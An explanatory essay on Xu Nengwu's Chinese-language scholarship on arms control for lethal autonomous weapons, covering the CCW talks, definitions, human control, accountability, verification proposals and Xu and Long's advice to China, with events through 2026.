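# Xu Nengwu on arms control for military AI and outer space

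## Who is Xu Nengwu, and what has Xu published?

Xu Nengwu (徐能武) is a Chinese scholar of international security who writes in Chinese, mainly on military rivalry in outer space and on arms control for weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) and have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. Xu signed a 2020 article on LAWS as a professor at the College of Liberal Arts and Sciences of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, Hunan province.

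### A university of the armed forces

NUDT belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, and answers to the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. It grew out of a military engineering institute that opened in Harbin in 1953, and it moved to Changsha in 1970. It still focuses mainly on science and engineering. NUDT built the Tianhe supercomputers, two of which were once ranked the fastest in the world.

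Security studies are a smaller part of the university, spread over more than one college. In 2019 Zhu Qichao directed an institute of national security and military strategy in NUDT's college for interdisciplinary research, while Long Kun, who wrote two articles on LAWS with Xu, was a master's student in Xu's college. *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will change future war"), by Zhu and Long (2019), reviews *Army of None*, a book by the American analyst Paul Scharre that the two had helped translate into Chinese. Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon working group that drafted the US directive on autonomy in weapons. Long therefore knew the American debate in detail, and much of the vocabulary that Chinese writers use for LAWS matches Scharre's.

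In *Starlink Militarization and Its Impact on Global Strategic Stability*, two NUDT researchers argue that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, will harm stability between states because of its military uses, the added risk of collisions in orbit and SpaceX's closeness to the US military. They expect other countries to respond in kind.

### The publication record

Four journal articles, from 2014 to 2020, show how Xu's interests developed.

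| Year | Title | Authors, in printed order | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 太空威慑：美国战略威慑体系调整与全球战略稳定性 (Space deterrence: changes in the US strategic deterrence system and global strategic stability) | Xu Nengwu, Huang Changyun | 外交评论 (Foreign Affairs Review), no. 5 |
| 2018 | 致命性自主武器系统及军控思考 (Lethal autonomous weapon systems and thoughts on arms control) | Xu Nengwu, Ge Hongchang | 现代国际关系 (Contemporary International Relations), no. 7 |
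| 2019 | 联合国CCW框架下致命性自主武器系统军控辩争的焦点与趋势 (Focal points and trends in the debate on LAWS arms control under the UN CCW framework) | Xu Nengwu, Long Kun | 国际安全研究 (Journal of International Security Studies), no. 5 |
| 2020 | 致命性自主武器系统军控——困境、出路和参与策略 (Arms control for LAWS: dilemmas, ways out and a strategy for taking part) | Long Kun, Xu Nengwu | 国际展望 (Global Review) |

None of these journals belongs to the armed forces. The China Foreign Affairs University, which trains diplomats, publishes the first, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a foreign policy think tank, publishes the last. Xu was therefore writing for civilian foreign policy specialists as well as military colleagues.

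The 2014 title uses the term "strategic stability", which also matters for the later work. It means a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first, escalate a crisis or race to build arms. Strategists coined the term for nuclear weapons, and writers on space and on autonomy have since borrowed it. The two subjects are also connected in practice. Zhu and Long, citing Scharre's book, report that a weapon that needs no radio link to its operator helps stability by giving an enemy less reason to attack communications satellites at the start of a war. But commanders can't contact the same weapon after launch, so they may be unable to halt an escalation that neither side wants. Scharre compares this with the Battle of New Orleans, which the British and Americans fought because news of the peace had not yet reached the battlefield.

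### Authorship and funding as evidence

Xu co-wrote all four articles and is first author of three. Long is first author of the 2020 article, which gives the fullest account of how Xu would control LAWS and what China should do in the talks. By then Long was a doctoral student as well as Xu's colleague. A reader cannot tell which of them thought of a given proposal, or whether Xu would have put it the same way alone, so it is safest to attribute the article's claims to both and assume only that Xu was willing to sign all of it.

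Zhu and Long list the 2018 article first in a footnote of representative research on autonomous weapons, ahead of several American works, and refer readers to the 2019 article for the state of the CCW talks. These citations show that Xu's work was used at NUDT, but they are weak evidence of wider influence because Zhu worked at the same university and Long co-wrote one of the two articles.

According to its funding note, the 2020 article came from a 2018 project of the Office for International Military Cooperation, the part of the Central Military Commission that manages the armed forces' dealings with foreign militaries. Such notes are routine in Chinese social science, and the funder is often civilian. The National Social Science Fund, for example, funded *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* ("The alliance politics of 'human control' in the global governance of LAWS") by Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023).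 (The Zhu here is Zhu Rongsheng, not NUDT's Zhu Qichao.) Long and Xu's funder, by contrast, has a practical interest in how China conducts itself abroad on military questions.

That places the article close to the PLA's diplomacy but does not make it policy. The note does not show who chose the question, whether anyone in the office approved the answer, or whether Chinese negotiators ever used it. China states its official positions in government white papers and in the papers its diplomats submit to the CCW. The November 2025 white paper on arms control has a chapter on space, cyberspace and AI together, as Jiang (2026) notes in a volume from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. The overlap with Xu's subjects shows that Xu works on matters the government cares about, but it is not evidence that Xu shaped the chapter.

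### Arms control and the weapons in question

Arms control means limits on the research, production, storage, deployment or use of weapons, and on the facilities, activities and people connected with them. It is broader than disarmament, since states can agree to restrict how they use a weapon without giving any up.

Scharre found that the success of past attempts at arms control depended on three things: how terrible the weapon's effects seemed, how useful soldiers thought it was, and how well the parties cooperated. Zhu and Long divide the successes into two groups: limits on weapons whose harm to people outweighed their military value, such as landmines and cluster munitions, and limits on weapons that threatened strategic stability, such as nuclear and chemical arms. Judging by this record, autonomous weapons are a hard case, because armies see great value in them and because non-governmental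 organisations were pressing hardest for limits in 2019, whereas major military powers had led most of the successful bans.

States also disagree about what a LAWS is. A usable starting point is a weapon system that can select and attack targets without human intervention and that can kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, presented a broad definition at a CCW meeting in April 2016. Its statement of views, *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions, meaning that it can search for, identify, track and select a target, and then use force against it, without human intervention. The weapon does not have to be lethal. The definition covers some weapons already in service, which the ICRC considers an advantage because lawyers can then assess real weapons as well as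 hypothetical ones.

China has preferred a much narrower definition, which the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing covers in its glossary of military AI terms, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024). In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable system has five features: it is lethal, it runs without human control through the whole task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that go beyond what people expected. An acceptable system may be highly autonomous so long as it stays under human control. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, fitting an off switch is enough to exclude it. A ban using China's definition would therefore cover very different weapons from one using the ICRC's.

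### In, on and out of the loop

Most of the debate about LAWS concerns the human's role in relation to the machine. The usual scheme for describing that role starts from the OODA loop, a model of combat by US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A fighter observes, orients (makes sense of the situation), decides and acts, and whoever completes this loop faster and more accurately tends to win. Zhu and Long set out Scharre's three positions for the human and praise the scheme as simple and clear.

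- **In the loop.** The machine does part of the task, then stops and waits for a person's order before it goes on. Scharre calls this semi-autonomous and puts precision-guided weapons here.
- **On the loop.** The machine observes, decides and acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Aegis, the US Navy's air and missile defence system for ships, is the standard example of such supervised autonomy.
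- **Out of the loop.** The machine completes the whole cycle with nobody able to step in. Scharre's example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them.

Autonomy can be measured by the task as well as by the position of the human. A missile may steer itself towards a target that a person has picked, which makes it autonomous in steering but not in choosing the target. Scharre also ranks machines by complexity, from an old thermostat to a programmable one to a driverless car that is given a destination and plans the rest. The more complex the system, the harder it is for its user to predict what it will do. Anyone writing a rule about LAWS has to specify which of these measures "autonomous" refers to.

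Armies have reasons to reduce people's direct control of weapons. One remotely piloted Predator drone needs dozens of people to fly it and analyse its data, so more autonomy saves staff. Machines also react far faster than people, which matters most when many missiles arrive at once. And a weapon that can finish its task alone keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link.

Keeping a person nearby does not guarantee good decisions either. In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air defence system mistook a friendly Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, which Scharre attributes to too much trust in the machine. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* trusted their automated system too little. They mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The value of a human veto therefore depends on the information, time and judgement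 of the person who holds it. This is a particular problem for on-the-loop control, because a supervisor with only a second or two to object may in practice have no say.

### The CCW and its expert group

The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980. Its main text sets general terms, and separate protocols deal with particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States can add a protocol on LAWS, but they work by consensus, so a single government can block it. The older protocols each cover a recognisable device or a particular way of wounding. Autonomy is harder to regulate this way because engineers can add it to almost any weapon.

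The treaty belongs to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Under its three core principles, which Zhu and Long discuss in turn, an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must not use weapons that cause needless suffering. They explain that the last principle hardly applies to LAWS, because autonomy changes how a weapon makes decisions, not how it injures. The other two do apply, more strongly in some places than in others. In the deep sea or in space, where there are few or no civilians, an autonomous weapon could comply with proportionality fairly easily. In a crowded city it would have to weigh lives against military advantage, which the AI of 2019 could not do. It is also unclear who is responsible for a wrongful killing when no person chose the target.

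CCW members began discussing LAWS in 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a body of state delegations that has been the main forum for the subject since. Scharre blamed its slow progress on the lack of a definition, uncertainty about how armies would use the technology, and governments that wanted to protect their advantage in a new field. The remedies in Scharre's book include a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, a ban only on those that target people, a code of conduct, and a general principle on human judgement in war. Zhu and Long complain that Scharre gives little detail on any of them.

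By their account, states broadly accepted by 2019 that people must keep some ability to intervene. But Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that governments still disagreed on what form human control should take and how much was enough, with the clearest split between a group of developed states around the United States and an alliance of thirteen developing countries.

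## How would Xu control autonomous weapons, and would it work?

Xu's first article on LAWS, written with Ge Hongchang in 2018, mainly argues that controls are needed. Lyle Goldstein of the US Naval War College summarised it for American readers in *China's Olive Branch to Save the World from AI Weapons* (The National Interest, 2019). Xu and Ge describe an arms race already under way on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Their examples include the X-47B, an American drone that flies from aircraft carriers, and an unmanned armoured vehicle that Russia sent into combat in Syria. They fear that machines without emotions or ethical judgement will commit massacres, and that such weapons make it much easier to start a war. They also object that killing a suspect by drone denies that person a fair trial, but this would be equally true if a human pilot were at the controls.

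Xu and Ge want states to negotiate a framework through the UN, based on transparency and legal principles. They suggest starting with a small group of specialists in robotics, computer science, law, ethics and defence. Goldstein noted that the recommendations were not very specific. Long and Xu provided the detail in an article two years later.

### Obstacles and remedies

Long and Xu see both political and technical obstacles to arms control for LAWS. The political obstacles are disputed definitions, unequal political will and the military appeal of AI. Long and Xu's remedies roughly match the obstacles, as follows.

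| Obstacle | Remedy |
|---|---|
| States disagree about what a LAWS is | Ban only weapons that kill with no human control, and regulate the rest |
| Some states want a ban and others want no treaty | Add a new protocol to the CCW |
| Armies find AI very useful | Leave most autonomous weapons legal, with stronger national reviews of new weapons |
| Degrees of autonomy are hard to tell apart | The same weapons reviews |
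| Nobody may be clearly to blame for a wrongful attack | Make responsibility follow the chain of command |
| Compliance is hard to verify | Detect unlawful killings afterwards |

Long and Xu call the first remedy a discriminating ban (甄别性禁止). It avoids part of the dispute over definitions, because states would only have to agree which weapons are the most autonomous, not where autonomy begins. Many governments have since moved towards a similar plan. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law and limit all the others. This approach divides weapons by whether they can comply with the law, whereas Long and Xu divide them by degree of autonomy. An unsupervised torpedo in an empty stretch of ocean might comply with the law despite having no human control, while a supervised drone in a crowded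 city might not comply.

The remedy for unequal political will is weaker. In August 2019, 29 states supported a ban and 12 opposed a treaty. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, which makes it less threatening to reluctant states, but under the consensus rule any of the 12 could have blocked one. States would therefore have to settle most of their differences before they could use this remedy. The number of supporters has grown since then, but Stop Killer Robots' November 2026 count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, covers states that want binding rules of some kind, a looser demand than a ban.

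None of the remedies makes AI less attractive to armies, and it has become more attractive since 2020. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, reports that Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, too many to steer easily one by one. The discriminating ban deals with AI's appeal mostly by requiring little of armies. How much it requires depends on what "no human control" means.

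### The rules a machine would have to meet

Long and Xu measure LAWS against five parts of international humanitarian law: distinction, proportionality, precautions in attack, the protection of people out of combat, and the Martens clause. Distinction and proportionality depend on context that a sensor may not pick up, such as whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding sheep.

The people who plan and order an attack have a legal duty to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and choose means that spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty gives a recall command some legal importance. A gunner cannot recall a shell, but it lands within minutes, whereas a drone may search for hours while civilians move into the area.

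The law also forbids attacks on prisoners, on people too badly wounded to fight and on soldiers who clearly show that they want to surrender. Raised hands, a white cloth or a dropped rifle can signal surrender. Recognising these signals is much harder for software than recognising the shape of a tank.

The Martens clause dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899 and is named after the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in cases no treaty covers. In 2016 the ICRC used it to ask whether those principles allow a machine to make life-and-death decisions in war without human involvement, which it considered the central ethical question. The clause applies even without a new protocol, so it is useful to anyone who wants limits soon. But lawyers dispute whether it can outlaw a weapon by itself, and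 a government that opposes a ban can say that public conscience is hard to measure, so the clause is probably better used to argue for a new rule than to replace one.

All these duties fall on people, and the ICRC points out that nobody can transfer them to a machine. Commanders therefore need to be able to predict what the weapon will do. A fixed missile-defence gun that does one task in a simple setting may be predictable enough, but a mobile weapon that has several tasks, searches a wide area and can change its own goals may not be.

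Several of these rules are easier to apply to equipment than to people, which supports Long and Xu's further suggestion that states consider banning systems that target people, while being more lenient on those that target objects. At the time of the ICRC's 2016 paper, armies would have given up little under such a ban, because most automatic defences then in service fired at missiles, rockets or vehicles, and the sentry guns on some borders apparently still had remote human operators. The distinction is imperfect, since vehicles have people in them and a weapon that targets lorries can hit a civilian one.

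States have not taken up the idea. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to adopt the expert group's draft text, but also asked them to extend its prohibitions to systems that target people. Stop Killer Robots (2026) also criticized this omission.

### A munition that can be recalled

Suppose a commander launches a small drone with a warhead towards an area ten kilometres across, with instructions to find air-defence radars. The drone searches the area, picks a radar and dives into it. Nobody approves the target, but an operator can send a recall signal until the last few seconds. The Harpy comes close to this, and its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2025).

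This munition is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's broad definition, which Long and Xu praise. But the definition they recommend to China, from a 2018 Chinese position paper, covers only weapons whose attack nobody can stop once it has begun. The munition can be recalled by signal, so it falls outside that definition.

Other official definitions classify the same weapon differently. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) describes a LAWS as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. The recallable munition fits that description. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US directive treats human-supervised, or "on the loop", weapons as a separate category. A munition with an operator watching it might belong in that category.

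Long and Xu's two preferences can be reconciled. A protocol could regulate all weapons that meet the broad definition and ban only those that meet the narrow one. The munition would then be legal but regulated. This plan is coherent, but it would ban very few weapons.

A manufacturer can take a weapon out of the ban by adding a recall command. The rule would not require anyone to use the command, or ensure that the operator has enough time and information to use it well. One operator could also be responsible for recalling fifty munitions. And an enemy can jam the link, so that a munition that could be recalled at launch can't be stopped an hour later. The drafters of a protocol would have to specify which moment determines whether the ban applies. This would happen often, since armies want autonomy partly so that weapons keep working under jamming.

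The test can also pick out the wrong weapons. The ICRC noted that shutting off a weapon is especially difficult under water. A simple torpedo that waits on the seabed for a passing warship might fail the test, while a much more capable drone with a radio would pass. The test also gives the ability to switch a weapon off far more importance than the ICRC did. The ICRC treated it as one of several means of control, along with limits on the weapon's task, type of target, area and time of operation.

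China's official version is narrower still. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, points out that a weapon must have all five traits to be covered. An army would have little use for such a weapon because commanders want to control their own weapons, so a ban would mostly forbid what they already avoid.

Besides its narrow ban, the article outlines a much broader one in its suggestion about people and objects. A ban on systems that target people would cover the munition if it targeted soldiers instead of radars, whether or not anyone could recall it.

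### National reviews and the chain of command

If the ban is narrow, regulation has to cover most autonomous weapons. Long and Xu rely on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. These reviews take place before the weapon is used, and states can improve them without a new treaty.

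These reviews are also weak at present. The ICRC reported in 2016 that few states carried them out and that no standard methods existed for testing autonomous weapons. When a weapon chooses its own targets, reviewers have to judge how reliably its attacks would comply with the law in every setting where soldiers might use it. Software that learns or receives updates may later differ from what the reviewers tested. States that import weapons often cannot independently check the software functions that shape targeting, as The Future Society, a policy institute, found for African markets. Each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, so the reviews give its rivals little reassurance.

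On blame, Long and Xu would make responsibility follow the chain of command. The difficulty is that criminal law usually requires knowledge or intent. A programmer cannot know where soldiers will use the weapon years later, and a commander may not know which target it will choose. The ICRC nevertheless thinks that existing law can deal with many cases:

- A programmer who deliberately builds a weapon to commit war crimes is criminally responsible.
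- So is a commander who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters into a populated area.
- A commander who uses a weapon knowing that its effects are unpredictable may be guilty of recklessness.
- The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, whoever made the mistake.

On this view, there is no gap in accountability so long as a person decided to use the weapon. GIGA, a German research institute, argues instead that no single person understands or controls the system's decisions well enough to be legally culpable. The dispute is largely about whether a reckless decision to launch is enough for guilt. If it is, the chain of command can identify who is responsible for the recallable munition, since somebody launched it and somebody could have stopped it. But the blame could fall unfairly on a junior operator who had three seconds to notice an error.

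This remedy is the closest to what states later drafted. The March 2026 draft text said that responsibility cannot pass to machines and referred to a "chain of human command and control", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026). Human Rights Watch noted that the September version calls for oversight by a responsible chain of command and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Neither document is evidence that Long and Xu influenced the drafters.

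### Verification after the attack

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. For nuclear arms, inspectors can measure something physical. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, they used radiation detectors to tell missile types apart by their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent. Long and Xu raise a separate difficulty, that developers can hide military algorithms in civilian products.

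Specialists broadly agree that checking in advance would fail. ICRAC (2018), a committee of academics who campaign for robot arms control, called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains that an army could let inspectors read its code, then upload a different version after they left. Long and Xu therefore have good reason to look at what happens after an attack. But they rely on detecting unlawful killings, which is different from detecting the use of a banned weapon.

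A search for unlawful killings can miss a banned weapon, because the weapon may kill an enemy soldier lawfully. It can also find attacks that don't breach a ban on autonomy, such as a human pilot's unlawful bombing of a wedding. In the best-known alleged case of an autonomous attack, a UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone that way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do it, as Kallenborn recounts. Soldiers who retreat without surrendering are lawful targets, so even if the allegation is true, a search for unlawful killings might have missed the attack.

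The method is better at finding large, visible abuses, such as repeated strikes on civilians in places where witnesses have phones. It works worst at sea or in space, where there are few witnesses. It also detects nothing before the first use, so a state could hide a stock of banned software until a war began. This is a serious problem for strategic stability because fear of such a stock gives rivals a reason to build their own.

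Kallenborn proposes looking for signs of autonomy rather than crime. Reactions too fast for a person are one sign, and so is a swarm too large for human operators, although drones on pre-set GPS routes can look similar. Crashed drones provide better evidence. One that cannot receive remote commands very probably acted autonomously, and one without a chip designed for AI probably could not have. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, leaving investigators with much less evidence.

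Altmann has a more ambitious scheme, which grew out of work with Mark Gubrud in 2013. A treaty would require a responsible person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and states would keep records to prove it:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander. The weapon records each shot and its time.
2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from it.
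3. Right after the attack, the station sends its code to the weapon, which proves that a link between them existed.
4. Inspectors collect the codes, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, the inspectors ask for the records of some attacks, chosen at random or on suspicion, and check that they still produce the same codes.

This would reveal who controlled an attack without giving away military secrets during the fighting. It would work less well for the recallable munition, which destroys itself. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station before the strike, and that the station compute both codes. No separate record would survive on the weapon, so inspectors would depend more on the state they were checking.

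Targeting software hidden in civilian drones would be harder to control. Altmann's scheme works on weapons that a state has declared and fitted with recorders. A delivery drone with a dormant targeting program would have no recorder, because a state that wanted to cheat would not add one. Kallenborn observes that a simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball guns that aim themselves. If investigators can find the wreck of a commercial drone, it may be easier to analyse than that of a military model, because commercial drones use known parts and software.

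Other proposals would watch the weapon continuously. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests inspecting which subsystems AI chips control, storing a hash of the approved code, and attaching a monitor that measures radiation from the electronics. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adding tamper-resistant devices to military systems. If the devices only report, a state can stop the reporting at any moment and break its promise. If they can also enforce rules, they give a much firmer guarantee, but an army would have to accept hardware that can override its commands in battle. These methods, too, apply only to weapons that inspectors know about.

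### The case for a narrow ban

A defender of the discriminating ban can answer that governments might agree to it, because a rule that does not ban the recallable munition gives major powers much less reason to block it. There is a precedent in the same treaty, whose members in 1995 banned lasers designed to blind people permanently but left armies free to use lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. A narrow ban can also be expanded later. ICRAC proposed that states begin with a general promise to forgo fully autonomous weapons and add detailed limits as they learn more. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* likewise urges governments to abandon a "ban or bust" mentality.

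This is a serious argument, but the rule would be hard to verify. Altmann thinks the easiest rule to check would be a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors can see guns and bomb racks. However, about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up. Long and Xu's rule is easier to accept because it bans some weapons while allowing nearly identical ones, but that similarity also makes compliance hard to check. The difference between a legal munition and a banned one could be a single setting that disables the recall signal.

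A modest approach has not been enough so far either. The Review Conference of November 2026 had a two-tier draft available and ended with an agreement to hold more talks after opposition from the United States and Russia, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Uppsala University (2026) proposes that willing states leave the consensus process and write a treaty by vote, as others did for cluster munitions in Oslo. Such a treaty could be broader than Long and Xu's protocol, but at first it would not bind the largest military powers, whose weapons are the main reason for wanting one.

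## What does Xu advise China to do about international rules on military AI?

Xu's advice to China builds on a study of the Geneva talks. In the 2019 article, Xu and Long sorted the CCW debate into technical, ethical, legal and military questions and forecast what the talks would produce. In the 2020 article, Long and Xu recommended how China should respond. The talks have continued for several years since then, so readers can now check the forecasts against events.

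### The debate in 2019

The main technical question was what counts as a LAWS, and whether the term covers weapons already in service or only future ones. The ethical question was whether a machine may decide to kill a person. Lawyers argued over whether existing humanitarian law was sufficient and who would be responsible for a wrongful attack. On military questions, governments disagreed about whether autonomy would make wars easier to start or spare civilians through better aim.

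In 2019 states affirmed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for using them, and that the talks should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. They did not agree on how to define the weapons, how much control people must keep, or whether to write a treaty, so a government could accept all eleven principles and still build most of the autonomous weapons it was planning.

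Xu and Long expected four results: a working definition, ethics built into weapons, a mechanism for legal review, and a political declaration or legal instrument that suspends deployment.

### How the forecasts turned out

Of the forecasts, the one about a working definition came closest to being right. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes delegates still debating how to characterise LAWS in September 2025. By December the CCW GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed on a wording, on the condition that nothing was agreed until everything was. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 parties to the CCW had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons.

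The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, calls the result a "characterization", and the report leaves open whether any future instrument will be binding. The December draft was much broader than the definition that Long and Xu wanted China to defend. Xu was right that states would find a working definition, but they seem to have chosen one different from China's.

The forecast about ethics has proved less accurate. To build ethics into a weapon, engineers would have to write software that lets the machine apply a rule by itself, such as sparing a soldier who surrenders. States have mostly put duties on people instead. The expert group's 2023 report, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, calls for limits on the types of target and on the length and scope of an operation, and for proper training of operators. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting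 that the 2026 report requires human judgement and control, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects. (The record of that meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is a speech-recognition transcript.) Engineers can build some of these limits into a weapon, for example with a timer that switches it off, so the forecast is defensible if read loosely.

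Each state still conducts its own legal reviews of weapons. In the Lieber Institute article on China's position, Gerald Mako writes that China reveals very little about its reviews, and that other major powers also share little about the systems they are building. A common review mechanism would require governments to accept outside standards, which several refuse to do. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Turkey said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the report's references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing law.

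Nobody has suspended deployment. The 2023 report comes closest, saying that states must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law, but this largely restates a duty they already had. The United States launched a voluntary political declaration on military AI the same year, which calls for responsible use rather than a halt.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The best chance of a binding instrument came at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Over the week, the supporters kept making concessions to win over Russia and the United States.

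| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

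Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations". The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. A declaration or a treaty could still result, but any state can block it. Xu and Long's last forecast has therefore not come true, and the wording agreed in Geneva sets no date for it to do so.

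### What China should ask for

Long and Xu first advise China to work through the UN. The CCW is an attractive forum for China because it has a veto there and the United States and Russia take part. But the UN also includes the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over China's objections. In November 2025, 156 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution to complete the elements of an instrument. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. The advice to work through the UN therefore leaves open which of these forums China should use.

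Long and Xu also advise China to define LAWS as fully autonomous weapons only, and to refuse to hand life-and-death decisions to machines. These two recommendations are hard to combine, because the recallable munition chooses its own target but still falls outside the narrow definition. Long and Xu could reply that the decision belongs to the person who can call it back. But China could also uphold the principle in speeches while using the definition to exclude most of the weapons the principle seems to cover.

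Long and Xu also want rules that protect civilian AI. The same image-recognition software can sort parcels or find tanks, so a broad ban on the technology could do a lot of damage outside the armed forces. Few governments dispute this, and it is one reason most proposals regulate weapons and their use instead of algorithms.

Long and Xu's proposal for a UN-based international AI centre is more original. The expert group met for only ten days a year from 2024 to 2026, whereas a permanent centre with technical staff could study incidents, develop test methods and train officials from countries with few AI specialists. It would be less useful for checking compliance unless armies gave it access to their systems, and nothing in the talks so far suggests that they would. The UN set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its mandate leaves out military uses. China proposed a World AI Cooperation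 Organization the same year, but mainly for civilian development and governance, so the military part of Long and Xu's proposal still has no institution behind it.

Finally, Long and Xu suggest starting with autonomous nuclear weapons, where states could agree more easily. Few states have nuclear weapons, and all of them have an interest in preventing a machine from starting a nuclear war by mistake. Later events partly support this view. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while talks on conventional LAWS were still stuck on basic terms. However, their affirmation was a single sentence with no means of verification. It also doesn't address what happens after a human gives the order, which matters for weapons such as Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo.

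The suggestion also has a practical problem, because Long and Xu want a LAWS protocol under the CCW, which covers conventional weapons and so is the wrong forum for the subject they want to tackle first. China would need a second set of talks, probably among the nuclear powers. Success there might build trust, but it would not settle the harder questions about drones, which armies use every day and much smaller states can afford.

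### Preparing for the talks to fail

The second half of the advice assumes that all this may fail. Long and Xu doubted that the United States would accept a treaty on LAWS, or keep to one if it did. They cited the INF Treaty, a 1987 ban on American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in August 2019.

The example shows that a major power can withdraw from arms control, but not that the United States is unusually unreliable. The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating the treaty and complaining that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles it banned. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001. One could instead conclude that agreements decay when the parties can no longer resolve suspicions of cheating. That would count against Long and Xu's own scheme, which relies heavily on finding violations after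 an attack.

Their doubts lead them to recommend bottom-line thinking (底线思维), a common phrase in Chinese official language for preparing for the worst outcome while working for a better one. They advise China to pursue arms control and develop military AI at the same time, and to press ahead with civil-military fusion (军民融合), the policy of sharing technology, people and production between the civilian economy and the armed forces.

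Military-civil fusion makes two of their other aims harder to achieve. They want to shield civilian AI from arms control, but foreign governments have more reason to restrict a Chinese company's access to chips or software if its work also goes to the PLA. They also worry that developers can hide military algorithms in civilian products, and closer ties between the two sectors make that easier.

### A hedge or an obstacle?

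One can read this advice as ordinary prudence, since no treaty restrains China's rivals and a state that stopped developing military AI alone would gain little safety. Events in 2025 and 2026 seem to support Long and Xu's pessimism, because the United States voted against the General Assembly resolution and then helped weaken the text in Geneva. The United States also builds autonomous weapons while taking part in talks about them.

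Building weapons does not have to spoil negotiations. In 1979 NATO decided to station new missiles in Europe and offered at the same time to negotiate limits on them. NATO deployed the missiles, and the INF Treaty later removed them along with their Soviet counterparts. A defender of bottom-line thinking could hope for something similar with AI, though it would be harder to verify than the destruction of missiles, which inspectors could watch, because they could never be sure that every copy of a targeting program was gone.

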